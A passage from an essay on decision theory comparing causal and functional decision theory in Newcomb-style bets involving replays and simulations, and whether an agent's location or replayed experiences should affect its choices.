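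This kind of reasoning fails for some bets. Suppose the machine compares the live output with a single replay of the trial. It pays $5 if both accept, nothing if both refuse and $10 if they differ. If f is deterministic, the outputs can't differ, so an FDT agent accepts and gets $5. A CDT agent that might be either the trial run or the live run holds the other run's output fixed. Whichever output it expects from both runs, it prefers to give the opposite one, because a mismatch pays $10. Cooper and colleagues' method assumes that any random choices at different places are independent, and they show that the method needs this assumption. A replay violates the assumption because it repeats the original coin toss.

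### When location still matters

Bentham's Bulldog also objects that decision theory usually assumes self-interest, and a self-interested simulation wouldn't care what the real agent wins. The objection works against the CDT version of the argument. If the simulation ends once it has chosen, neither choice benefits it, while the real agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. A selfish CDT agent that thinks it is equally likely to be either one therefore expects $500 more from two-boxing than from one-boxing. A selfish FDT agent still one-boxes, because if f returns "one-box" and the agent is the real one, it gets the million.

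Location can also be evidence about what the world is like. *Naturalized induction* describes two possible worlds, each containing an agent with a button. Pressing it creates 1 unit of value in the first world and destroys 50 in the second. You know that the agent in the first world is an instance of you. If the agent in the second world is also an instance of you, you shouldn't press. If that agent isn't, your existence shows that the second world isn't actual, so you can safely press.

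Whether a replay in the second world could be you doesn't matter in either of two cases. If the states came from a run of f in that world on your present input, you might be that run, so your existence doesn't rule the world out even if a replay couldn't be you. If the states came from dice, your choice makes no difference to what the replay does.

The clearest exception is an agent that cares only about its own experiences. Suppose it can swallow a bitter pill, which lowers its enjoyment by 1 unit, and then eat a meal that raises it by 4. Someone records only the minute with the pill and replays it nine times. If the replays involve no experience, the agent gains 3 units by taking the pill. If each replay feels just like the original, and the agent is equally likely to be in the original or any of the nine replays, it expects to lose 0.6 units and should refuse.

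Both sides can agree that the replays would have been different if f had returned "refuse". They disagree about whether the replays contain any unpleasantness, and the replays' dependence on f can't settle that. An agent that cares about everyone's experiences would also need to know whether they do, but it could add up the ten minutes without knowing which of them was its own.
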